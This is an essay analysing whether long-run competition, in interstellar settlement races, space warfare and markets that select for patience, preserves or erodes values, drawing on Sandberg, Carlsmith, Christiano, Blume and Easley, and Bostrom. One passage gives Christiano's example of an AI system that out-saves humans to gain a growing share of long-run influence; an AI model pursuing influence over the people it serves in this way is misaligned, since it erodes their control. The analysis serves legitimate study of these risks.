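In Sandberg's race, a small lead in resources becomes a monopoly even though neither group's values slow it down. This is a serious problem for the argument that competition leaves values intact, which usually assumes that agents who compete equally well keep their shares, as they do in the replicator equation. Taylor's theorem about coalitions does not rule out such a monopoly, since it guarantees a minority nothing. An agent with unusual values that starts with less than a rival could therefore lose everything, even if those values do not slow its growth.

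The race also changes how much Shulman's trillionth matters. If two groups had equal resources and chance played no part, a four-day delay from carrying a purpose would lose every contested galaxy. In practice, chance would play a large part. If accidents shifted each arrival by a thousand years or so, the four-day delay would change the odds of arriving first by only a few parts in a million. But accidents of that size would hardly help a group that is 15 million years behind because it has fewer resources.

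Sandberg's result depends on transparency. A poorer group could give up most of its targets and send a few very fast probes to the best ones. If the richer group found out, it could send fast probes too and still win, but it would have to abandon some of its other targets, at least at first. The poorer group therefore has good reason to hide its plans or choose its targets at random.

Dust and gas also limit how fast a probe can safely travel. Sandberg estimates that a cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7 per cent of the speed of light. Once both groups' probes reach their maximum safe speed, putting more energy into each probe gains nothing. Sandberg compares extra probes at that point to lottery tickets. The richer group can launch more of them, but the poorer one has some chance of winning, and the final shares could be closer to the starting ones.

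A richer group can also lose by hurrying. In one of Sandberg's examples, it holds 80 per cent of a solar system's resources and launches probes directly at a destination 200 light-years away, arriving after 240 years. The poorer group's slower probes would take 361 years. But if the poorer group first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for the longer journey, it can arrive after 214 years. The plan fails if it gathers resources for less than 7 years or more than 40. Sandberg calls this a major strategic mistake by the richer group, which could have claimed the nearby stars itself.

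For the same reason it can pay to start late. A group that plans to travel a distance L at speed v₁ should wait for a time w to reach a higher speed v₂ if

L (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > w

On a journey of a billion light-years at close to the speed of light, a speed increase of one part in a billion justifies waiting a year to launch. Sandberg infers that rational groups might all wait until technology stops improving. The richer group would then win as before, so the poorer group may prefer to launch early and in secret.

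This rule lets us compare the delay from carrying a purpose with the delay from deciding on one. Over 10 billion light-years, Shulman's payload delays arrival by about four days. A civilisation that spends an extra year deciding on its purpose, without gaining any speed in the meantime, arrives a year later, a delay about a hundred times as long. One reader of Carlsmith's talk worried that a race to launch probes would put people who want to reflect at a disadvantage. A single year of reflection matters little when accidents shift arrivals by far more, but a million years could be decisive.

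Unlike Hanson, Sandberg found no support for the view that settlement must squander much of the universe, because a civilisation needs only a small part of the space it can reach to bring its probes close to the ceiling. The exception is a race at the ceiling, where groups may launch any number of probes as a gamble. Sandberg still thinks settlement could do harm, because groups that lose contact before they agree on rules may fight or use up resources early. He thinks most of the value of those resources lies in using them in the very distant future, and that using them too soon could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰.

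### What pure expanders gain by burning

Carlsmith's pure expanders can burn things that everyone else wants to keep, an advantage that Shulman's calculation of payloads leaves out. In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith imagines one that burns a new galaxy as fast as possible to gain 1 per cent in speed on the way to the next. A civilisation that wants to use galaxies cannot do this everywhere, because it would have none left. Carlsmith says that whether burning works this well depends on the physics of space travel, in which he is no expert.

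Sandberg's formula gives some idea of the size of the advantage. If a group's probes travel at 87 per cent of the speed of light, using twice as much mass to launch the same probes raises their speed to 97 per cent. Doubling the mass again raises it to 99.2 per cent, and a third doubling to 99.8. Each doubling takes more extra mass than the last and adds less speed. No pure expander can travel more than 0.8 per cent faster than a rival at 99.2 per cent, however much mass it uses.

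But over a billion light-years, 0.8 per cent is a lead of nearly 8 million years, easily enough to win a galaxy that both want. To keep up, the rival would have to burn about as much as the pure expander. Shulman thinks it would do so only as long as it gained more from burning than it lost. If so, the pure expander has an advantage only where the speed it gets from burning a galaxy is worth more to it than the galaxy is worth to anyone else. Such cases may be common early in the race and rare near the end. Neither Shulman nor Carlsmith has calculated how much of the universe would remain unburned.

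### Whether the first to arrive can keep what they find

All of these models assume that whoever settles a place first can hold it. Sandberg justifies this by arguing that a defender who can turn matter into energy can threaten to destroy everything before an invader gets it, so an invader who wants resources would only lose by attacking. If he is wrong, a civilisation that stops expanding and starts using its galaxies becomes a target. Carlsmith points out that such a civilisation might have to keep arming against pure expanders, and could not negotiate an end to the arms race with an agent that values weapons and growth for their own sake.

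One reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance of defence dominance at about 80 per cent. The reader meant that whoever reaches resources first can easily defend them, because everything in space is far away and hard to reach quickly. On this view, doing nothing about pure expanders would lose roughly 20 per cent of the future's value in expectation.

That figure assumes that pure expanders cause no loss if defence is easy and take everything if it is not. If burning destroyed a tenth of the value even where defence is easy, the expected loss would be 28 per cent. The 80 per cent is also one person's judgement, backed by only a few lines of reasoning. The reader agreed that precautions would be necessary while the question is open. Carlsmith said in the talk that he was surprised at how confident people are about war in space.

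Millidge has made a more detailed case for the defender. In a 2026 video about Millidge's analysis, Rob Wiblin imagines a war between two neighbouring galaxies 2.5 million light-years apart. Each has a civilisation that uses the energy of all its galaxy's stars. The attacker has three weapons worth considering.

Lasers are the most frightening of these weapons. If the attacker could combine the output of its whole galaxy, the beam might carry 10³⁵ watts, enough to break up the Earth in about a thousandth of a second, and it would arrive without warning. But the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It will hit a star or planet, whose movements are predictable, but almost certainly miss a habitat that has been changing course at random.

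Missiles travelling close to the speed of light can steer towards a moving target. But a missile at 90 per cent of the speed of light gives the defender up to 250,000 years of warning, and nudging it off course takes far less energy than launching it did.

Invasion ships have the worst prospects because they must slow down. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) reproduces Millidge's explanation that the ships must carry and accelerate their braking fuel, and that their exhaust points straight at the enemy when they brake. The burn could last for thousands of years in full view. Sails that brake by magnetic drag would also emit radiation that reveals them. Sandberg calculates that, even with a perfect rocket, a ship arriving at 87 per cent of the speed of light must set out with enough fuel to make its starting mass 3.7 times what it delivers.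 For a ship arriving at 99.5 per cent, the ratio is about 20.

Wiblin concludes that an attacker would nearly always use up more resources than it could win. He makes an exception for attackers that value destroying the other side for its own sake. A pure expander does not, so it would normally do better to look for empty galaxies.

The reader who gave the figure of 80 per cent also raised the main counterargument, that the most useful structures may be the hardest to protect. The most efficient way to use a star may be to surround it with enormous structures, which cannot dodge lasers. To be safe from lasers, a civilisation would have to take its stars apart and distribute the fuel among billions of moving habitats. Wiblin describes this as somewhat less efficient, but nobody in the debate has estimated the loss. If it is a few per cent, the civilisation can still defend itself with little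 sacrifice. If it is closer to half, the threat of attack does much of the damage of an attack, because the civilisation must give up half of what it could have achieved.

The defender's advantage is also smaller at short range. A missile fired from ten light-years away at 90 per cent of the speed of light gives little more than a year of warning, and an attacker using a laser needs to predict the target's movements over only 20 years. Agents who begin the race in the same solar system will be much closer together, and will have little of the dispersal and surveillance on which Wiblin's conclusion depends. He says that humanity, with nearly everything on one planet, is as vulnerable as it could be. So defence may become easy only after the contest for the first few thousand stars is over.

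If defending territory does become easy, the result of that contest may be permanent. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that the first owners of strongly defensible star systems could hold them indefinitely, and that even if some later changed hands through trade or gifts, the final distribution would depend heavily on the original one. Defence dominance therefore helps an agent that already has territory and wants to wait before using it, but not the poorer group in Sandberg's race, which never gets any territory to defend.

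### Destroying what nobody can take

A resource that cannot be stolen may still be easy to destroy. The most extreme possibility is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state. If it is not, a disturbance could push it into a lower one, creating a bubble of altered physics that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. If advanced technology could trigger this, an agent with very few resources could ruin the universe for everyone, and no local defences would help. Making stars explode or collapsing objects into black holes could cause similar destruction on a smaller scale.

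The reader who favoured defence dominance put the chance that agents in our universe could trigger something like vacuum decay at around 40 per cent. They did not count this against defence dominance because nobody gains resources from vacuum decay. That is a reasonable use of the term, but it means the 20 per cent estimate of what is at risk leaves out one of the largest dangers.

Physicists who know the subject seem to consider it less likely. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) wrote to 105 researchers and received 20 answers. On average, the respondents thought it 45.6 per cent likely that our vacuum could decay. Assuming it could, eleven put the chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably set off the decay at zero, several of them because the hot early universe or later natural events would already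 have done so. Five put it between 90 and 100 per cent, reasoning that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do anything the laws of physics allow.

The paper gives the average answer to this second question as 18.8 per cent, though the individual answers it describes would average at least 25. Multiplying either figure by 45.6 per cent gives a chance of roughly 10 per cent that someone could cause vacuum decay, which is large for an event that would end everything. This is only a rough guide, because respondents were split into two camps with opposite opinions, and Stone and colleagues suspect that some gave low answers for fear of alarming the public about particle accelerators.

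A pure expander would have little reason to cause vacuum decay, since the decay would destroy the space it wants to expand into. Another commenter suggested that an impatient agent might have a reason, and the reader agreed that this was possible in principle. Suppose such an agent wants to use a region quickly, while its rivals want to use it slowly over a very long time. If the agent starts the decay near the centre, the outer parts survive until the bubble reaches them. That may be long enough for the impatient agent, and its rivals would have less reason to fight for a region they could no longer use slowly.

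## Saving as much as the most patient competitor

An agent that copies every investment its rival makes will still fall behind if it spends more of the proceeds. In Christiano's example, people hold 99 per cent of all resources and an AI system holds 1 per cent. Suppose the AI invests everything, while people invest a tenth of what they have and use up the rest. The AI then invests 1 unit and people invest 9.9. If both earn the same return, the AI ends up with 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9 per cent, of long-run influence.

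Christiano called this gain a "one-time advantage" for whoever cares more about the long run, and did not think it changed the basic logic of copying. People's share falls by 8 percentage points, and after that their investments keep pace. They would lose far more if they did not start with a large majority of the resources. If each side started with half, people who invested a tenth of theirs would end up with only 9 per cent of the total.

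The loss also happens only once if people set the long-run part aside and leave it alone. Suppose instead that both sides earn 5 per cent a year, and that the AI reinvests all its earnings while people reinvest a tenth of theirs. People's wealth grows by 0.5 per cent a year and the AI's by 5 per cent, so the AI catches up after about 105 years.

Wei Dai's worry that people might later regret their impatience applies even here, since a one-time advantage could deprive them of much of the future's value. So it matters whether an agent's impatience is part of what it wants or a mistake about what it wants. An agent that really prefers using resources now to having far more later loses nothing by its own standards when its rival ends up with more. Christiano replied that he also worries about people who do not understand or care about the long-term future.

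### The thrifty and the improvident

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, imagined families that live for ever and discount future satisfaction, each at its own constant rate. A family whose discount rate is below the interest rate gains by waiting, so it saves and its spending rises over time. A family whose discount rate is above the interest rate spends early, and its spending later falls. Ramsey expected that the economy could reach equilibrium only when it had divided into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level", where bliss means having everything they could want.

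He also considered people who care nothing for their heirs. Each of them starts work with no capital, saves when young and spends everything before dying. Patient people still save more than others, but no fortune outlives its owner, so their advantage cannot build up over generations. Selection for patience therefore needs something that lasts, such as a family or an institution that passes on both its wealth and its habit of saving.

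*On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker, 1980) made Ramsey's conjecture precise by adding a rule that no household may borrow. *On Ramsey's conjecture* (Mitra and Sorger, 2013) explains that Becker's economy has only one state in which nothing changes, where the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages.

Suppose the most patient household discounts the future at 1 per cent a year and the next most patient at 3 per cent. As long as capital earns more than 1 per cent after depreciation, the most patient household keeps saving, and the extra capital lowers the return. The return settles at 1 per cent, which is too low for anyone else to want to save.

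Becker's impatient households keep their wages because they cannot borrow against them. In 1982 the economist Truman Bewley studied an economy without this limit. Households there can borrow against their future wages, and all but the most patient consume nothing after some finite time. Households whose labour was worth nothing would be in much the same position even if they could not borrow.

Mitra and Sorger also asked whether Becker's economy reaches its steady state. If households adjust their saving continuously, it does, and from some date onwards the most patient household owns everything. If time passes in separate steps, the economy can instead move in cycles or chaotically. Economists have built examples in which impatient households never permanently run out of capital, or in which the most patient household runs out again and again. Real households decide neither continuously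 nor all at the same moments, so the models show a strong tendency for patient households to end up owning the capital, but not that this is inevitable.

### Why tastes drop out

These models assume that everyone knows what will happen. The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied traders who disagree about the future and can bet on it. Their 2006 paper, *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proves that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, one in which nobody can gain without someone else losing, only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives. A trader's discount factor, β, is the weight they give to satisfaction one period later, so a trader with a β of 0.99 is more patient than one with 0.97. Trade leads to a Pareto-optimal allocation if markets are complete, meaning that traders can buy a contract that pays out in any event they choose.

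Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, give a short proof for an economy whose total resources stay within fixed limits. A Pareto-optimal allocation maximises a weighted sum of the traders' expected utilities, where trader i has weight λᵢ. At the maximum, moving a little consumption from one trader to another cannot raise the sum. So for any two traders, at any date t and after any history of events,

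λ₁ β₁ᵗ p₁ u₁′(c₁) = λ₂ β₂ᵗ p₂ u₂′(c₂)

Here pᵢ is the probability that trader i gave to that history in advance, cᵢ is the trader's consumption, and uᵢ′(cᵢ) is the value to the trader of a little more. Rearranging gives

u₁′(c₁) / u₂′(c₂) = (λ₂/λ₁) × (β₂/β₁)ᵗ × (p₂/p₁)

If the traders have the same beliefs and trader 1 is more patient, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the left-hand side must too. Total resources are limited, so trader 1 can never consume so much that more consumption becomes worthless to them. The left-hand side can therefore shrink towards zero only if the value of more consumption to trader 2 rises without limit, which requires trader 2's consumption to fall towards zero.

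The proof assumes that more is always better, that each extra unit adds less utility than the one before, and that a trader with almost nothing would place enormous value on a little more. Under these assumptions, the shape of the utility functions affects how fast trader 2 declines but not whether it declines.

The calculation is simplest with logarithmic utility, where marginal utility at consumption c is 1/c. If two traders have discount factors of 0.99 and 0.97, the less patient trader's consumption relative to the other's is multiplied by 0.97/0.99 each period. After 100 periods, this ratio has fallen to about 13 per cent of its starting level.

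A trader with logarithmic utility spends a fraction 1 − β of its wealth each period, which is 1 per cent for the patient trader and 3 per cent for the impatient one. If they start equally rich, the impatient trader consumes three times as much at first. The patient trader's consumption overtakes the impatient trader's after about 54 periods, and after 100 periods the impatient trader has 13 per cent of the patient trader's wealth.

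This theorem supports part of the argument that competition does not favour any particular final values. If two traders are equally patient and have the same beliefs, neither can drive the other out of the market, even if one spends its income on cathedrals and the other on banquets. But every trader in the model can earn equally well, so the theorem does not cover an agent whose values stop it from making profitable investments.

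Patience can also make up for bad judgement, up to a point. In a survey of this research, Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, define a survival index for traders who bet on repeated independent events:

log β − I

I measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the true probabilities, and is zero if they are correct. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes.

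For example, suppose the traders bet on a fair coin. A trader who thinks heads has a 60 per cent chance has an I of about 0.0204, almost exactly the difference between log 0.99 and log 0.97. A patient trader with this belief therefore does about as well as an impatient trader who is right. The patient trader wins if it believes 55 per cent and vanishes if it believes 70 per cent. When everyone is equally patient and some traders have correct beliefs, only traders who come to have correct beliefs survive. The economist Alvaro Sandroni had already shown this in 2000 for a more specific kind of economy.

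An equally good index does not guarantee a steady share. Suppose two equally patient traders with logarithmic utility start with equal wealth, and one thinks a fair coin has a 60 per cent chance of heads while the other thinks 40 per cent. Each head multiplies the first trader's relative wealth by 1.5, and each tail divides it by 1.5. If 55 of the first 100 flips are heads, which is not unusual, the first trader has 58 times as much as the second. In the long run, each trader will at some time hold nearly everything. So an agent that wants to keep its share has to make the same bets as its rival, rather than different bets that are equally good.

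### When the patient agent loses

The proof depends on limits to total resources. In an economy that grows for ever, the patient trader may become so rich that more consumption is worth almost nothing to it. Blume and Easley's survey works through a case in which the value of an extra unit of consumption falls in proportion to c^(−γ). Written in terms of γ, the index becomes

log β − I − γg

where g is the economy's growth rate. Economists usually call γ risk aversion, but Blume and Easley point out that it would matter here even if there were no risk. It measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as the trader gets richer.

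Suppose the economy grows by 2 per cent a year and everyone's beliefs are correct. A patient trader with a β of 0.99 and a γ of 3 has an index of about −0.07. An impatient trader with a β of 0.97 and a γ of 1 has an index of about −0.05, and so eventually owns nearly everything. The patient trader has less reason to save because it expects to be richer later, when extra consumption will matter little to it.

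In *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008), the same three things determine which investors survive: accurate beliefs, patience and risk aversion. Yan finds that even slight differences in preferences can let an investor with persistently false beliefs dominate the market.

This is a serious exception to neutrality, because γ depends on what an agent ultimately wants. Among equally patient and accurate agents, growth favours those whose values are hard to satisfy. An agent with a γ of 3 could keep up by saving as if its γ were 1, but it would be saving too much by its own standards.

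Judging one's own consumption by other people's, which economists call *catching up with the Joneses*, can also help an agent survive. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) finds that if all agents have the same risk aversion and it is above 1, those with the strongest such habit survive in a growing economy. One plausible reason is that an agent that expects everyone else to get richer will need more later to feel equally well off.

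The rules also change if a model separates an agent's attitude to risk from its attitude to time. *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs* (2026) notes that in such models a less accurate investor can dominate if investors dislike risk more than uneven consumption over time.

Incomplete markets can reverse the result even without growth. In an example from Blume and Easley's survey, two equally patient traders save by buying the same asset, which doubles their money each period. One trader knows this, while the other always expects the money to triple. With the preferences Blume and Easley chose, traders save more when they expect a higher return, so the optimist gradually comes to hold nearly all the wealth. The two start with equal wealth, but ten periods later the accurate trader has less than 2 per cent of the total.

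The optimist is not penalized for its error because nobody can bet against it. If the traders could buy a contract on whether the asset would double or triple, the optimist would lose its money on bets that never paid off. Blume and Easley admit that they contrived the example, but the mechanism is general. A group that wildly overestimates what its savings will achieve may save more than one that judges correctly. They also cite an economy with only money and one risky asset, in which a trader who is both accurate and patient disappears.

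Organisations can fail in a similar way by serving their owners well. The survey describes a model by the economists Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends almost certainly go bankrupt eventually. Firms that follow other rules have some chance of surviving for ever, so after a long time nearly all the survivors are firms that did not maximise profits.

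Blume and Easley had earlier asked which rule for saving and betting would beat all others in a complete market. The winning rule is to save at least as large a fraction of wealth as anyone else and to divide bets in proportion to the true probabilities. A pure expander could follow this rule, but so could an agent with any other purpose if it were willing to put off most of its spending.

Markets can also be very slow to eliminate investors with false beliefs, and Yan's calibrations suggest they are far too slow for the process to be of much practical use. In the coin example, a trader who thinks a fair coin has a 51 per cent chance of heads, and who is as patient as an accurate rival, takes about 3,500 flips on average to fall to half of the rival's wealth. Differences in patience work faster. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.97, the less patient trader falls that far behind in about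 34 periods.

### Taxing and seizing savings

If patient agents are gaining too much influence, a majority may decide to tax them. But in Becker's model, an equal tax on everyone's returns would reduce the economy's capital without changing who owns it. The most patient household would save until its after-tax return matched its discount rate of 1 per cent, and that return would still be too low for the others to save.

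A tax that is heavier on large fortunes, by contrast, can stop the patient household from pulling ahead. Suppose capital earns 4 per cent before tax. If the patient household pays three-quarters of its return in tax, it keeps 1 per cent. If a household with a discount rate of 3 per cent pays a quarter, it keeps 3 per cent. Each household then earns just enough after tax to be willing to hold capital.

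Other policies can have the same effect. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, studied an economy where new agents keep arriving with no wealth. Depending on conditions, either the most patient agents own all the capital or others hold some as well. They prove that public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy for capital can move the economy from the first outcome to the second.

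A subsidy for capital could spread ownership, probably because it leaves savers with a higher return, as the other two policies do. In an economy with newcomers, the return can stay above the most patient agents' discount rate, because those who already own capital must keep adding to it as the population grows. If the return also rises above the discount rate of less patient agents, they start to save too. So whether a policy penalises saving is a poor guide to whether it ends the advantage of the patient.

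Expropriation is harder to plan for than a tax. A 2 per cent annual chance of losing everything lowers a saver's expected return by about 2 percentage points. If only the patient saver faces this risk, it cancels the advantage of a 1 per cent discount rate over a 3 per cent one. The saver then has about a 13 per cent chance of keeping its fortune for a century.

A large fortune that nobody is using tempts others to seize it, as Henry VIII seized the property of English monasteries. An agent that plans to save for a very long time therefore needs to protect its wealth, and spending on protection slows the growth of that wealth. But if everyone faces the same risk of seizure, the wealth of patient agents who escape it still grows faster than that of impatient agents who also escape.

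### From patience to altruism

Christiano argued for optimism in 2013 on the grounds that "what natural selection selects for is patience". He expected patient people to gain influence by earning more through investment, perhaps by having more children as a way to shape the future, and by using political power to affect the distant future instead of winning today's disputes. He concluded that preferences about one's own life would eventually die out, leaving people who care about what society is like over the longest timescales.

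Some evidence supports the part about families. In *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate*, Stefanski and Trew (2020) try to explain why real interest rates fell from about 12 per cent in the fourteenth century to just over 1 per cent today. In a standard model with logarithmic utility, the interest rate equals the growth rate of consumption per person minus log β. Growth was close to zero for most of this period, so a rate of 12 per cent implies a β of about 0.89. Growth has since risen, which should have raised interest rates. They fell instead, so if the model is right, people must have become much more patient.

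Stefanski and Trew argue that selection made people more patient. Studies show that patience varies from person to person and that children partly inherit it from their parents. In a German survey, people who rated themselves as more patient on a scale from 0 to 10 had more children, even after Stefanski and Trew controlled for age, income and other differences. They built a model in which parents treat children partly as a form of saving, and set the spread of patience to match modern experiments. The model reproduces most of the fall in interest rates, although they did not fit it to that trend.

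The weak point in the explanation is the link between patience and children. The evidence for that link comes from one rich modern country, but the explanation works only if the link held for eight centuries. Even in the model, the most patient families may take thousands of years to become nearly the whole population.

Patience also seems to make whole countries wealthier. *Cross-country variation in patience, persistent current account imbalances and the external wealth* finds that countries with more patient people tend to earn more from abroad than they spend there, year after year, and so build up foreign assets. This is only a correlation, but the theory predicts it.

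None of this evidence shows that selection favours altruism. Ramsey's thrifty families care only about themselves and their heirs, yet they end up with the capital. A dictator who expects to live for a thousand years, or a company that wants only to grow, could be just as patient as any philanthropist. Christiano's conclusion applies to people who care only about their own short lives, because they have no reason to save for a time after their death, but not to those whose selfish aims last longer.

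Crawford considers several replies on Christiano's behalf. One is that impartial concern for others has a natural appeal that fanaticism lacks, though Crawford thinks this holds mainly in times of peace and prosperity. Altruists may also have better technology, at least for now, and may gain more influence because they have better judgement and are more willing to compromise.

The theorems about markets lend some support to the point about judgement, since false beliefs cost traders money, but only where someone can bet against those beliefs. For example, a fanatic who is wrong about the end of the world can still avoid losing money on land if he judges its price correctly.

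Steady growth may help altruists too. In another run of Crawford's model, people who share Christiano's values start at 5 per cent of the population and always propagate at a rate of 1.5. Ten fanatical groups start with 9.5 per cent each and take turns booming, with one at a rate of 2 while the other nine are at 0.8. At every moment some fanatical group is growing faster than the altruists, but each averages only 0.92 over a full cycle, so the altruists can come to outnumber them. This result depends on every boom ending, because a fanatical group that sustained its boom would outgrow the altruists.

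Crawford also doubts that patient altruists would outweigh people who care only about the near term, because altruists tend to hesitate over drastic steps. They give more weight to how much is at stake, they know they cannot predict the consequences, and they are unsure which values they would hold after more thought. People with short-term aims may have none of these concerns and may reshape institutions for their own benefit. Crawford gives the example of Donald Trump. He considers Trump probably a short-term thinker, but says his decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement could have had large long-term effects.

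This objection is strongest when selection is slow. Suppose a patient group starts with 1 per cent of all wealth and has an annual discount factor of 0.99, while everyone else's is 0.97. Under the logarithmic model, the group needs about 225 years to reach half of all wealth. During that time the impatient majority could start a ruinous war, use up something irreplaceable or write laws that nobody can later change.

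## Paying for values that cannot wait

People can put off acting on values about the final result. Someone who wants to build a cathedral, for example, can save for 200 years and then build a bigger one. But many people also care about what happens on the way there, and someone who wants never to lie can't make up for 200 years of lying afterwards. They have to spend resources on these values during the contest, while a rival who doesn't share them can invest those resources instead.

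### Rules and budgets

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described two ways of caring about people's rights. One is to aim for as few violations as possible. A sheriff with this aim might frame an innocent man to calm a mob that would otherwise kill many people. The other is to treat rights as side constraints, which limit what the sheriff may do whatever his goal is. He then may not frame the man, even if more rights are violated overall as a result. Rules against lying, stealing and exploiting the weak can all work as side constraints.

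Nozick left open whether a side constraint still holds when breaking it is the only way to avoid a moral catastrophe. An agent in a long contest needs an answer. If it allows an exception for catastrophes and counts losing the future to a ruthless rival as one, its constraint will lapse just when the contest becomes most serious. An agent that keeps the constraint even then has to accept that it may lose.

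A process value is a value placed on how life goes during the competition. Examples are leisure, the welfare of people alive now, conscious experience in whoever does the work, and time to reflect before doing anything irrevocable. Unlike a side constraint, such as a rule against any lying, a process value can usually be satisfied in part, so an agent can accept a little less leisure in a hard year.

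Whether a value can wait may depend on exactly what someone wants. Someone who wants the universe to contain as much leisure as possible can work now and leave the leisure to later generations, but someone who wants their own parents to have a comfortable old age cannot put that off, because the parents will be dead before the competition for resources ends.

### What a tenth of output costs

Suppose two agents would each grow by 5 per cent a year if they invested all of their investable output. One does so, while the other spends a tenth of this output on process values and grows by 4.5 per cent. By the formula for unequal growth rates, the second agent is 90 per cent as large as its rival after 20 years, 37 per cent as large after 200 years, and less than 1 per cent as large after 1,000.

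An agent that expects the contest to last 20 years might well accept this in exchange for two decades of decent life. In an endless contest, an agent that spends any constant proportion of its investable output on process values will eventually fall below any given fraction of its rival's size. Spending a twentieth instead of a tenth only doubles the time this takes. To finish a 1,000-year contest at least 90 per cent as large as its rival, an agent can spend only about a five-hundredth of its investable output on process values.

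The result is very different if the agent spends a fixed sum each year. Suppose it starts with 100 units of wealth, earns 5 per cent a year, and spends half a unit a year caring for a particular group of people. In the first year this is again a tenth of its earnings. But 10 units invested at 5 per cent would pay for the care indefinitely, so the promise costs the same as giving away 10 units at the start. The agent's wealth relative to its rival's falls towards 90 per cent but never below it, however long the contest lasts.

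An agent may be able to act on some process values without falling behind, even in an endless contest. The welfare of people alive today is the best candidate, as long as the number of people the agent cares for does not grow with its wealth. Leisure for every worker is much harder to sustain, because an agent that doubles its workforce also doubles the working hours it gives up.

### Bostrom's futures without leisure or minds

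Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two ways that beings who spend resources on what they value could lose to beings who do not. Both begin in a world where minds can run on computers and copy themselves easily.

In one future, these minds increasingly buy services they used to perform for themselves. A mind that needs arithmetic for its accounts hires a specialised module because the module does it better than any general-purpose mind could. If minds outsource their other faculties too, the economy may become a network of efficient components, none of them a person and perhaps none of them conscious. In the other future, whole minds survive but do nothing except work. Bostrom suggests they might give up things such as humour, love, games, art, friendship and parenting. He calls agents who still spend resources on such things "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing.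 If these activities no longer help anyone to earn or reproduce, eudaemonic agents will grow more slowly than the rest and become rare.

The survival of humour and art under past competition may be a poor guide to the future. Bostrom suggests that many forms of both began as displays that were hard to fake. A peacock's tail shows that the bird is healthy enough to bear the burden, and a good joke may show that the person telling it is clever. If future agents can inspect one another's abilities directly, they will no longer need such displays. *Technology will destroy human nature* adds that people have kept many of their traits because their bodies, minds and surroundings left them no choice. As technology loosens these limits, people will be able to get rid of traits that have become unnecessary.

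Bostrom described these futures as possible but did not claim they were likely. He argued that under some conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change what it takes to succeed, for instance by taxing agents who do nothing but compete. One country could not do this alone, because its most competitive agents would fall behind those of its neighbours.

One reply is that some valued things may come with competence. Carlsmith points out in his 2025 talk that pure expanders would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably need to be very intelligent. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious to some degree, a universe of pure expanders would contain a great deal of consciousness. Carlsmith regards this as an open question. He is less hopeful about beauty, giving missiles as an example of something that isn't that beautiful.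 He is also less hopeful about kindness, since an agent that cooperates only because it benefits has no reason to be nice to the weak.

If the reply is right about consciousness, a universe without conscious minds is less likely, but there is more reason to worry about suffering. Minds that can be conscious may also be able to suffer, and selection for hard work does not obviously favour happy workers.

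Another reply is that labour can be separated from the values that direct it. People who want leisure could leave the work to machines and live on the proceeds. Their leisure would no longer reduce the amount of work done, and would cost only what they consumed, which could be close to a fixed sum. This answers much of Bostrom's second scenario for anyone content to be an owner.

The separation does not help people who value doing the work themselves. Carlsmith expects human labour to become hopelessly uncompetitive once technology is advanced enough, so a world that still depended on it would need massive restrictions on competition. He does not personally favour that path. The separation also does not help people who care what the workers experience. If the cheapest worker is a mind that suffers, employing one that doesn't costs more, whoever receives the profit.

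### What honesty costs and what it earns

In Carlsmith's simplest case, a rival is willing to lie, cheat and steal when the agent is not. In a related case, the most competitive method is bad in itself because it involves suffering, exploitation or tyranny. The agent may have no rule against the method, but using it would create the kind of world the agent is trying to prevent.

Free societies have done well against dictatorships for about a century, and some people find this reassuring. Carlsmith replies that a century is very little evidence about all possible political systems. A system that is more competitive but much less pleasant may not have been tried yet.

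His third case is an agent that has to protect frail humans from a rival that has nothing as vulnerable to defend. Feeding and housing a fixed number of people may cost a fixed sum, but the cost of defending them may rise every year if the rival can afford more weapons every year. The agent would then grow more slowly for as long as the threat lasts.

The economist Robert Frank, in *Passions within Reason* (1988), argued that honest people can gain from their honesty. Many profitable ventures put partners in a position to cheat each other without being caught. A purely calculating person will cheat, so anyone who knows this will refuse to be their partner. A person who would feel too guilty to cheat is a better partner, and gains from this if others can recognise the trait. Frank thought they often can, because emotions show in the face, voice and manner in ways that are hard to fake.

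Suppose two honest partners earn 4 each and two cheats earn 2 each, while a cheat with an honest partner earns 6 and leaves the partner with nothing. An honest person can pay 1 to find out whether a potential partner is honest. When fewer than three-quarters of the population are honest, checking is worth it. Honest people then deal only with one another and earn 3 after paying for the check, while cheats are left with other cheats and earn 2. When more than three-quarters are honest, honest people do better by trusting everyone, but cheats then earn more than they do, over 5 on average. If whichever type earns more becomes more common, the population moves towards three-quarters honest and one-quarter cheats.

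In Frank's account, too, honest and dishonest people end up coexisting, so competition does not eliminate side constraints. But this outcome depends on honest people being able to recognise one another without too much effort. If a rival learns to imitate every sign of good character, checking becomes useless. The outcome also depends on people needing partners. A rival that can take what it wants by force, or make trustworthy partners by copying itself, loses little from a bad reputation.

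Honest people can also punish cheats. Suppose cheating raises a group's growth by half a percentage point a year. If the authorities have a 5 per cent chance each year of catching the group and seize a tenth of its wealth when they do, its expected loss is also half a point a year, and any heavier penalty makes cheating unprofitable. The honest majority may have plenty of time to organise this, because a group of cheats that starts with 1 per cent of all resources and grows half a point a year faster than everyone else needs about 920 years to reach half.

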